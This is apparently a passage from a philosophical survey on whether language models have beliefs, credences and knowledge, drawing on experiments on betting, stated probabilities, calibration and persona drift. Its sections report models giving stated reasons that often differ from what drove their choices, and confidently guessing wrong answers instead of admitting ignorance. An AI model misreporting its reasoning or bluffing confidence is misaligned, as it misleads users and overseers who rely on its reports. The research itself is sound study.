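Chalmers has proposed propositional interpretability, a programme for describing AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true, or wanting or intending it to be. An example is "the model believes that viruses are not alive". This description would be more useful for predicting what the model will write next than a probe that detects only the concept "virus" in the model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein are optimistic that internal evidence can contribute to such descriptions, because researchers can inspect every number in a model, whereas the behavioural evidence is limited.

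Friedman and Duede doubt that this advantage is as large as it seems. Their main objection is that probes can't distinguish believing something from accepting it, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing his defence, but have no opinion on the matter outside work. What she accepts guides her behaviour, has to be fairly consistent, and can concern any subject, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

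A belief should stay the same across contexts and change in response to evidence, while acceptance depends on what is practically at stake. The chatbot's "no" might express a belief that viruses are not alive, or it might show only that the chatbot accepts the textbook view in conversations that look like homework. To find out, a researcher could change the purpose of the conversation, for example from homework to a debate about the origin of life, without changing the evidence. She could then supply new evidence about giant viruses without changing the purpose. She would have to use the same definition of "alive" throughout.

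Friedman and Duede support their case with a comparison from neuroscience. Someone who examined an ostrich feather without ever having seen a bird fly would be unlikely to work out that feathers help birds to fly. Researchers have to observe what the whole animal does before they know what its parts might be for. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend observing behaviour while varying the prompt, the system instructions, the earlier conversation and the tools available. They think internal methods have some value but can't provide most of the explanation.

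The argument is convincing for single probes, and the history of truth probes supports it. When researchers tested the early probes on new sentences, they found that the probes failed, and Slocum and colleagues needed a debate to expose the weakness of the prompted facts. The criterion of use also depends on behaviour, since applying it means checking whether changing a state changes what the model writes. But a researcher can record activations while she varies the evidence and the stakes. If the chatbot switched to "yes" in the debate about the origin of life while the state that had guided its "no" stayed the same, the recordings would give her some reason, which its answers alone would not, to think that it still believed viruses were not alive.

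## Belief as a pattern of behaviour

People who think beliefs are inner states will want recordings like these. Other philosophers hold that a belief is a pattern in what someone does and would do. The man with the umbrella also brings in his washing, warns his neighbour, and would be surprised if the sky cleared. People say he believes it may rain without looking inside his head, and few would take it back if his brain turned out to store information in an unexpected way.

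### Dispositions and predictions

According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to have the dispositions that usually go with believing it. A disposition is a tendency to react in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a glass's tendency to break when dropped. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version he calls superficialism. Freedman and Toni (2026) explain in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* that, on this view, belief consists of stable patterns in outward behaviour and related dispositions, regardless of the underlying architecture.

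No single disposition is essential. The man could leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet and still believe that it will rain. He only has to fit the usual profile well enough, which allows for borderline cases, like the woman who insists that a spider is harmless but won't go near it. On this account, the extent to which the chatbot that answers "no" about viruses believes they are not alive depends on how well its other behaviour fits that belief, such as whether it would correct a pupil who puts a virus on a poster of living things. Some dispositionalists also include dispositions to feel things, such as surprise, and no test of a model's outputs could show whether it has those.

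Daniel Dennett made famous the view called interpretationism. On Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. We have to attribute beliefs and desires together, because carrying an umbrella, for example, is evidence that a man expects rain only if he wants to stay dry. Goldstein and Lederman apply the definition to chatbots. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises their conclusion that a chatbot tends to act as if it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants to achieve whatever goals the prompt gives it.

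Most philosophers don't accept that the right kind of behaviour is enough for belief, as Chalmers acknowledges in passages that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Chalmers therefore uses the interpretationist's definition of belief to define "quasi-belief" instead. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing something, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. This lets people describe chatbots without first settling the theory of belief. Congdon, a blogger, objects that this approach only postpones the question people care about.

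### A thermostat and a very long list

Accounts based on behaviour seem to count too many things as believers. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room falls below 20°C, and we could predict this by supposing that it believes the room is too cold and wants to warm it. Dennett was willing to count the thermostat as the most rudimentary kind of believer. Chalmers says something similar about a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment, and concludes that quasi-beliefs are easy to have.

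An interpretationist can deny that a thermostat has beliefs by requiring that attributing beliefs to a system predict more of its behaviour than a simpler description does. The thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, because "it closes a switch below 20°C" already predicts everything it will do. A dispositionalist can point out that people who believe a room is cold also fetch jumpers, close windows and complain, and that the thermostat does none of this.

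It is harder to exclude a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour of typing. When a user types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It would discuss viruses as sensibly as a biologist, but only by looking up its replies. Block concluded that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour. If he is right, the same is probably true of belief.

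Nobody could build this machine, because even if a user had only ten sensible things to type at each of 50 turns, the list would need 10⁵⁰ conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A superficialist can say that our concept of belief doesn't have to work for impossible machines, or accept that this one would have beliefs. But smaller versions do exist. A student who has memorised the answers to 500 past questions looks like an expert until asked a new question, and so does a model whose training data included the test. An interpretationist therefore has good reason to test predictions on new cases and new kinds of question.

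### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder reasoned that if a model acts as though it has a degree of belief about some fact, one number should be enough to predict its answers to many different questions that depend on that fact.

The study used 500 cases from each of three domains, and each case had an unknown yes-or-no fact. The medical cases were patient profiles from an American health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second set came from transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. The third set described social-science experiments, and the model had to predict which of two conditions would give the higher average result. Each model answered 16 questions about every case.

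| Type of question | Number | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | How probable is it that the patient has the disease? |
| Likelihood in five categories | 2 | Is it very unlikely, somewhat unlikely, and so on? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should the patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case costs four times as much as a false alarm |
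| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

Smolin and Wilder call the number they are looking for z. It lies between 0 and 1, and they infer it entirely from the model's outputs. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that z determines the probability P of a "yes" as follows:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z))

Both sides are logarithms of odds, so a z of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, enters the formula as the logarithm of 4. Each question has its own constants α and β, which together set how high z must be before "yes" becomes more likely than "no". β, which must be positive, also controls how sharply the answer changes around that point. When the model gives a probability as its answer, the researchers assume that its answers scatter around z.

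The constants stay the same for every patient, and only z may differ. This restriction is essential because a sufficiently flexible formula could encode any behaviour in a single number.

After fitting the constants, Smolin and Wilder tested them on cases they had set aside. They inferred z from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (the concordance index), compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs (R²). Less capable models scored much lower. They said "yes" more often when z was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy, whereas the most capable models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed value of z.

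In a stricter test, the researchers fitted the formula on two domains and two ways of posing the decision, then used it to predict answers in the third domain, with the decision posed in the third way. A model that had learned a separate stock response for each kind of question would probably fail this test. Predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, with R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but got considerably worse for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one barely improved the predictions.

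Evaluators will rarely want to ask 16 questions about every case. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For example, chance concordance is 0.50, so if the other answers had a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability had 0.86, the share would be 0.36/0.40, or 90%. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

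A hospital's risk calculator might also do well on this test if someone connected it to rules for screening patients and accepting bets, with its risk score serving as z. But describing language models as having beliefs is more useful, because their behaviour covers many more subjects than the calculator's would. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

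The prompts also asked models to reason before answering. A model may therefore have worked out the same probability afresh each time instead of retrieving a stored estimate. The difference matters to someone who identifies beliefs with inner states, but to a dispositionalist, a reliable tendency to reach the same estimate counts as a belief just as much as a stored estimate does.

The method works best on questions that have a factual answer. It would be hard to offer the chatbot a bet on whether viruses are alive, because nobody could say who had won.

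### What a refused bet shows

The bets make it possible to compare what a model says with what it does. Suppose it reports a 40% probability that a patient has kidney disease. The evaluator offers a bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability is p, the average gain is

pr − (1 − p),

which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). For r = 2 the threshold is one third. At 40% the bet gains 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, so a model that wants as many points as possible should accept.

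The model may refuse by chance. When α puts the switching point at one third, the formula gives odds of (4/3)^β that the model accepts. With β = 4 it accepts about 76% of the time, so refusing about one time in four would be normal. With β = 20 it accepts over 99% of the time, and a refusal would need another explanation.

That explanation could be a desire. The model might care more about losing a point than about winning one, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such caution is irrational. Or post-training may have made it reluctant to bet on a patient's health. In either case it could still have a credence of 0.4. Alternatively, "40%" may have been a poor report of its credence, and the refusal may be better evidence of it. One refusal isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, or to show that the model has no belief.

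If the interpretationist can invent a new desire whenever the model does something unexpected, her theory will fit any behaviour, so she has to use the same desire across cases. If the model refuses every 2-to-1 bet when it reports a probability below 50% and accepts every one above that, a single cautious threshold predicts its behaviour. But if it accepts at 15%, refuses at 70%, and shows no pattern over hundreds of bets, no stable combination of belief and desire will predict what it does, and she should conclude that it has no degree of belief that guides its betting.

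The weaker models that Smolin and Wilder tested fell between these extremes. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision posed another way. The strongest models showed little of this discrepancy and followed the instructed thresholds more closely. So for a weak model, a stated 40% can help an evaluator rank patients by how likely the model is to recommend screening, but she can't use it to predict the odds at which the model will bet.

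### Predictable choices, unreliable reasons

Freedman and Toni studied choices that involve trade-offs, and whether models can say what decided them. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither drug was better in every respect. The model had to pick the one that would most improve a patient's outcome over five years, and name the attribute that mattered most. Other problems had the same structure but concerned public policy or software.

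For each model and subject, the researchers fitted a formula to the choices on 400 problems:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

P is the probability of choosing option A. Each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on one attribute, and each β is the weight the model seems to give that attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for durability, and drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and two levels better on durability. These differences contribute +1.2, −0.9 and +0.8. If nothing else differs and β₀ is zero, the total is +1.1, so the formula predicts A, with efficacy as the main reason. A model that replied "A. Durability." would have made the predicted choice but given a different reason.

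On 100 new problems per subject, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices (95% confidence interval 79.4 to 81.2), averaged over four model families. The attribute the model named matched the formula's main reason only 61.0% of the time (59.7 to 62.4). Naming one of the four attributes at random would match about a quarter of the time, so the stated reasons carry information. When the researchers included an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models almost never named it.

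Some of the mismatches are unimportant, because two attributes can contribute almost equally to a choice. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, the stated reason disagreed with the inferred one 42% of the time, compared with 11% where the attributes were furthest apart. To see which reason was the better guide when they disagreed, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time from the prompt in 314 such cases. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%.

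Smolin and Wilder found that models accurately report how likely they think something is, while Freedman and Toni found that models don't accurately report why they made a choice. These findings are compatible. A wine taster can reliably tell us which bottle she prefers and still be wrong about whether the label influenced her. The inferred weights can also reflect preferences as well as beliefs, since a high weight for efficacy could come from a belief about what helps patients or from a preference for powerful drugs. Freedman and Toni claim only a weak form of superficial belief, limited to decisions like these.

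An evaluator needs to check a model's stated probabilities and its stated reasons separately. Good evidence that the probabilities predict the model's decisions doesn't justify crediting the reasons as explanations of those decisions.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Credences are supposed to be consistent with one another. If a model gives a patient a 40% probability of having kidney disease, it should give her a 60% probability of not having it. Smolin and Wilder cite several studies in which stated probabilities broke such rules, including *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* by Chacha Chen and colleagues (2026).

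*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models often violated the rules of probability when asked for related probabilities in separate conversations. The probabilities of all the possibilities didn't add up to 1, a narrower claim got a higher probability than a broader one that included it, or two descriptions of the same event got different probabilities. Within a single conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. Without written reasoning, models also failed to update their probabilities accurately on evidence, even in a setting simple enough for a formula to give the right answer.

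Khurram Yamin and colleagues used another rule, the law of iterated expectation, in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). Under this rule, a probability should equal the average of the values it could take after new information, weighted by how likely each value is. Suppose a model gives a patient's blood test a 20% chance of being positive, and puts the probability of kidney disease at 70% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. Before the test, its probability of kidney disease should be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%. If it gives 30%, its credences conflict, though the conflict doesn't show which of them is wrong.

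These failures are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results, because all 16 of their questions about a patient concern the same claim, while the rules of probability connect different claims. A model could behave as if it has sensible credences but add ten percentage points whenever it reports one. If its credence in kidney disease were 40%, it would report 50% for kidney disease and 70% for no kidney disease, which is incoherent because the two add up to 120%. Its reports would still put every patient in the right order and predict its decisions very well. Yamin and colleagues make the related point that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities.

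There is more of a conflict with *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Arka Pal and colleagues, 2025), which reports that models' stated confidence does not align with their actions. Capability may partly explain this, since Smolin and Wilder found a mismatch in the weaker models they tested. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also cites earlier work in which larger models broke rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones. The type of task could also matter, since Smolin and Wilder studied one-off decisions in which the prompt contained all the evidence, and they don't claim that the same pattern holds elsewhere.

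Some incoherence in a model's probabilities doesn't rule out belief, just as it doesn't in people, but it does make those probabilities less reliable in further calculations. An engineer who multiplies several of them to estimate the risk of a chain of failures needs them to be coherent, whether or not the model has beliefs. A doctor who only wants the model to put the most urgent patients first can tolerate a good deal of incoherence.

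### What has the belief?

Models are more coherent within a single conversation than across conversations. We'd expect this if each conversation involves a separate quasi-agent, as Chalmers holds. A more mundane explanation is that the model can see its earlier answers and make the later ones fit.

Beckmann and Butlin explain that Chalmers rejects the model as the believer because it is an abstract function that never changes and because its behaviour varies so much between contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since one computer may process many conversations at once, and a single conversation can move from a server in New York to another in Texas. This suggests that the believer is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But some chatbots switch between models during a conversation, so Chalmers prefers a thread, a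 series of instances in which each takes over the conversation history from the one before.

Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model matters more than this. When a model processes a new token, it retrieves information it computed for the earlier ones, and this information is much richer than the written transcript. By their count, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 connections to earlier positions when it processes the 101st token. A new model can't use its predecessor's stored information, so it has to start again from the transcript. If the old model had planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the new one might end it with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation has had two minds in succession.

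The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that there is any lasting believer. He thinks the character who seems to persist through a conversation is an illusion, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin point to the stored information in reply. Keeling and Street (2026) also argue against him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defending the idea that characters can have minds with beliefs, desires and intentions.

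A persona could also be the believer. Chalmers describes emails from people who think a conscious being, often with a name like "Aura", has emerged from their conversations with a chatbot. Christina Lu and colleagues reproduced this kind of drift and found that the model's activations moved steadily away from a region associated with the helpful Assistant. When they pushed the activations back, the Aura-like behaviour stopped. Beckmann and Butlin edited only the stored information from a model's earlier replies in such a conversation. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model".

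This leads Beckmann and Butlin to suggest two further candidates. The first is a persona within a single conversation. On this view, a drift from the Assistant to Aura replaces one mind with another. But they note that Aura would begin with full access to the Assistant's earlier states. Similarly, the railway worker Phineas Gage kept his memories when his character changed after an iron rod went through his brain, and we usually say that he changed, not that someone new took his place.

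The other candidate is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces a persona wherever it appears, so every conversation with the Assistant would involve the same mind. If two users gave it credible but conflicting news, it would believe both stories at once. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, but a person can notice the change, whereas nothing connects the two conversations. The proposal also depends on personas having natural boundaries, for which there is only partial evidence.

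Congdon questions all of this because a chatbot's quasi-beliefs reverse immediately when someone tells it to play a villain. He thinks a state that one prompt can reverse is better described as a prediction that depends heavily on context. But actors reverse what they say just as quickly. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which convincing impersonations of historical figures left a model's internal representations of truth largely intact, while training that made a model broadly malicious changed them more. Researchers can look for the same difference in behaviour by asking the model a factual question outside the role.

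Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's belief depends on the particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, this time asking for one. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had started with.

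A second experiment used a model's answers after one piece of reasoning to predict its answers to other questions about the same case. The predictions were usually better when the other answers followed the same reasoning, but they were still useful when those answers followed a different piece. So a model has tendencies that it brings to every conversation, and each conversation develops them differently. We can attribute a belief to the model in general or to the model in a particular conversation, as long as we say which we mean and test that one.

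### How many runs, and of what?

An evaluator has to ask a question repeatedly to learn what a model tends to say, and how she collects the answers matters.

Suppose the stated probability for some question varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half of the variance comes from the reasoning, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. If she collects n pieces of reasoning and m answers from each, the variance of her average is

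100 × (0.5/n + 0.5/(nm)).

She could collect 25 answers in several ways:

| How she collects 25 answers | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 piece of reasoning, 25 answers | 7.2 points |
| 5 pieces of reasoning, 5 answers each | 3.5 points |
| 25 pieces of reasoning, 1 answer each | 2.0 points |

Asking a model the same question repeatedly after the same reasoning hardly helps, because all the answers share whatever that reasoning happened to emphasise. It is much better to have the model reason afresh each time.

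Running one prompt 25 times, fresh each time, can't reveal how its wording affects the answers. If a model is five points more cautious when a question mentions a bet, its answers will average five points too low, and more runs will just give a more precise estimate of the wrong average. A claim about the model's belief therefore needs several prompts that word the same question differently, with several runs of each. If the claim is about the Assistant, the evaluator should vary the conversations but check that the model is still answering as the Assistant, especially after a long exchange.

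The opposite design suits a claim about one conversation. Suppose a model has spent three hours investigating a fault in a power station, and the engineers want to know whether it will recommend a shutdown. The average opinion of 25 fresh instances could mislead them, because those instances haven't followed the same line of reasoning. The engineers should instead copy the conversation and ask each copy a different question, such as how likely the fault is to be serious or whether the model would restart the turbine. The model then can't adjust one answer to match another, so agreement between the answers is evidence about the instance that is about to make the recommendation.

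## Knowledge and confidence

The engineers at the power station need the model's recommendation to be right, and not just by luck. This is roughly the difference between knowing something and believing it.

Nobody can know something false. Mary may firmly believe that Hamburg is the capital of Germany, but she doesn't know it, because the capital is Berlin. It is harder to define knowledge in a way that excludes beliefs that are true only by luck. One traditional proposal is that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning true belief held for a good reason. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that this isn't enough. The stopped clock mentioned earlier is the kind of case he described, because the man had a good reason to trust the clock but was right only by luck.

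A model can also be right by luck. Suppose a textbook describes a virus but prints the name of a bacterium by mistake, and the description happens to fit the bacterium too. A model trained on that page may answer a question about the bacterium correctly, but only because of the misprint.

### Five definitions and their tests

Researchers often say that a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model that writes "Berlin" may write "Hamburg" after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and works out how to test a model against each. It counts a model as believing a claim if the model gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives.

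Under the coherent true belief definition, a model knows a claim if the claim is true and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. Fierro and colleagues applied this definition to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. So by this definition, the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals.

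That verdict seems harsh. People say "birds fly" even though they know penguins don't, and the model's statement that "mammals do not lay eggs" may have been a similar generalization. "Do any mammals lay eggs?" would have been a better question. The definition is also too strict for people, since every claim has infinitely many consequences and nobody believes them all. An evaluator can only test a sample of these consequences.

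Justified true belief requires less consistency, but it also requires a reason for the belief. The evaluator checks that the model is confident in a true claim, then looks for training text that states the claim or sound reasoning that leads to it. When asked to explain step by step, Llama-3 wrote that platypuses are warm-blooded, have fur and produce milk, and that they are unusual mammals because they lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model did know the claim by this definition. However, a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, so a good explanation shows only that a justification was available.

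The philosopher Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic and explains belief in terms of it. Fierro and colleagues apply this to language models by requiring a known claim to be in the model's "knowledge bank". Nobody has found such a component in an ordinary model. If the bank is instead defined as whatever the model says, the model would count as knowing even the false claims it makes, which would conflict with Williamson's view that only truths can be known. Fierro and colleagues recommend using other definitions.

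Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that reaches the truth through intellectual virtue, such as care in weighing evidence. To know a claim in this sense, a model would have to believe it, and believe truly, because of something in the model that aims at truth. To test for this, an evaluator might trace an answer to reliable training documents and use a probe to check that the model distinguishes them from unreliable ones. Alternatively, the evaluator could try to tell from the model's activations whether it recalled the answer or guessed. Neither method is an established test yet.

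The last definition, based on J. L. Austin's work, counts a true belief as knowledge if it leads to correct predictions about relevant matters. If a model has learned that a footballer has changed clubs, it should usually also be right about which league he plays in and where he lives. This definition resembles coherent true belief, but it covers only relevant consequences and allows some errors. Llama-3 meets it because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals.

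Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated a statement of each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
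| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The statement about true belief left out the coherence requirement, so some philosophers may have rejected a weaker definition than the one in the paper. Nobody knows how to test the definition that was most popular among philosophers. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 11% of philosophers said yes and 54% said no, compared with 34% and 31% of computer scientists. More said that models could have it in theory: 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists. These are small groups of volunteers, and 11% of the philosophers is about six people.

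### Does the chatbot know that viruses are not alive?

We can't apply any of these definitions until we settle whether the claim is true. Suppose the user stipulates that a living thing must have its own metabolism, which makes "no" the right answer to whether viruses are alive. If the chatbot consistently answers "no" and correctly explains that viruses depend on their hosts' metabolism, then by the justified true belief definition it knows that viruses are not alive.

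The evaluator then asks two more questions under the same stipulation. The chatbot says that all microbes are alive and that viruses are microbes. These answers imply that viruses are alive, so by the coherent true belief definition the chatbot doesn't know that they aren't.

Here the definition of "knows" changes the evaluation. One definition requires a way to grade explanations, while the other requires questions about microbes, and the same chatbot passes one test and fails the other. The evaluator can avoid choosing a definition by reporting both results without saying that the chatbot "knows". A teacher who wants good explanations and a librarian who wants consistent labels can then each use the relevant result.

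### Reliable without knowing why

A child who recognises her mother's voice on the telephone knows who is calling, although she can't say how she recognises it. The philosopher Ernest Sosa calls this animal knowledge, a true belief produced by a reliable ability. Reflective knowledge also requires some grasp of why the belief is trustworthy.

Language models might have only animal knowledge. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that they reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but have no reflective justification of their own. For example, a model can give the boiling point of ethanol without having measured anything. Hila also reserves the word "knowledge" for the reflective kind, so reliability alone would not give a model any. This restriction counts against crediting models with even animal knowledge, but it would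 also imply that the child doesn't know who is calling.

A more serious objection is that it's unclear which ability is supposed to be reliable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model is reliable at recalling capital cities but not birthdays, although it produces both kinds of answer by predicting text. Reliabilists face this difficulty with people too, and call it the generality problem.

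Kalai and colleagues offer a reason for the difference. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The user usually can't see how often a fact appeared. If the model could tell which facts it had learned well, it would have at least a little of what reflective knowledge requires. Researchers test for this ability by measuring the model's confidence.

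### Three measures of confidence

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three common ways to measure a model's confidence. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, ask the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer, or read the probability it assigns to a token such as "Yes" or "True".

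These measures can differ even for a single model and question. In the virus example, the model gave "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.2, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other tokens. Sampling settings change how often each token comes up. Temperature makes likely tokens more or less dominant, and top-p sampling excludes all but the most likely tokens. The table shows what an evaluator could report as the model's confidence in "no".

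| Measure | Confidence in "no" |
|---|---|
| Probability of the token "No" | 70% |
| The same, as a share of "No" and "Yes" together | 78% |
| Share of "No" in many samples, standard settings | 70% |
| Share of "No" in many samples, temperature 0.5 | 92% |
| Share of "No" in many samples, top-p of 0.6 | 100% |
| Percentage the model states | 80% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares each probability and rescales the results, which gives "No" a probability of 0.49/(0.49 + 0.04), or 92%. With a top-p of 0.6, only "No" can be drawn. The model's weights are the same in every row.

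Keeling and Street think the problem with sampling settings is solvable, because a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded reproduces the probabilities the model learned. They are less hopeful about treating token probabilities as credences, because credences concern claims rather than words. A model can affirm a claim with "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all such words, and there is no obvious way to include "probably" or "unsure". The probabilities also change when researchers rephrase the question.

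Agreement across samples has another weakness as a measure of confidence. A woman who is 70% sure it will rain, and has to answer yes or no, will say "yes" every time, not seven times out of ten. So even if a model has a credence of 0.7, we need a reason to expect its answers to vary in that proportion, and Keeling and Street note that nobody has given one.

### Is a model's confidence a credence?

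Keeling and Street argue that researchers who report that a model is 80% confident usually mean it literally. Researchers attribute to models confidence in claims about films and chemistry, not only in which word comes next, so the phrase can't just be shorthand for token probabilities. Many also say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, so they aren't only trying to extract useful numbers. Some warn that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person, which makes sense as a warning only if having a credence differs from producing a suitable number.

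Researchers may mean it literally when they say a model is confident, but if models have no credences, or degrees of belief, all such statements are false. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. Credences might explain how a model finds its way around a simulated room described in text, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes that detect truth in a model's internal states don't show that it has credences either, since a state could carry information about truth without being a degree of belief.

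Their third conclusion is that even if models have credences, the usual measures may not detect them. For example, a stated percentage comes from a random draw. But a random measure can still be informative, just as a noisy thermometer provides evidence of the temperature, especially if we take several readings. It is harder to show that the stated percentages are centred on a credence at all. Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities predict the best models' decisions is some evidence that they are, at least for anyone who thinks of credences as patterns of behaviour.

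### Does a model know what it knows?

An evaluator can check whether a model's confidence is accurate without deciding what confidence is. She collects all the answers the model gave with 80% confidence and counts how many are right. If about 80% are, the model is well calibrated at that level. She can test each measure of confidence in the table the same way and use the one that best matches how often the answers are right.

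A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. On yes-or-no questions where half the answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes, 50%" is perfectly calibrated but useless. A model's confidence should also be higher for answers that turn out to be right than for those that turn out to be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, as evidence that a model's replies and its activations both carry information about whether its answers are accurate. But *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding models only for correct answers often makes their calibration worse, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Adding a reward for accurate stated confidence improved both accuracy and calibration.

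Models may also put their confidence into words badly. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) gave eight open-weight models short stories in which, for example, someone has hidden a toy in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "has to" be in the third, but if it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the right expression 51% to 72% of the time (guessing would get 50%), and models with 70 or 72 billion did so 80% to 95% of the time. So when a small model writes "may", that could be the wrong word for its evidence.

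More capable models don't necessarily admit ignorance more often. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on the AA-Omniscience test in April 2026, the highest score of any model up to then. But when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times in ten. GPT-5.5 may still have had internal information that distinguished the questions it could answer from the others, and answered anyway, as students do when an exam has no penalty for guessing.

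### A scoring rule that discourages guessing

Most tests encourage models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), their later article in *Nature*, makes the same argument and says that confident falsehoods persist even in state-of-the-art models.

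They propose that the instructions state a confidence threshold, t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The average score for answering is positive exactly when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right therefore earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points and the same answer loses 1 point on average, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

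Kalai and colleagues recommend repeating a test at several thresholds to see whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. They call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state a percentage.

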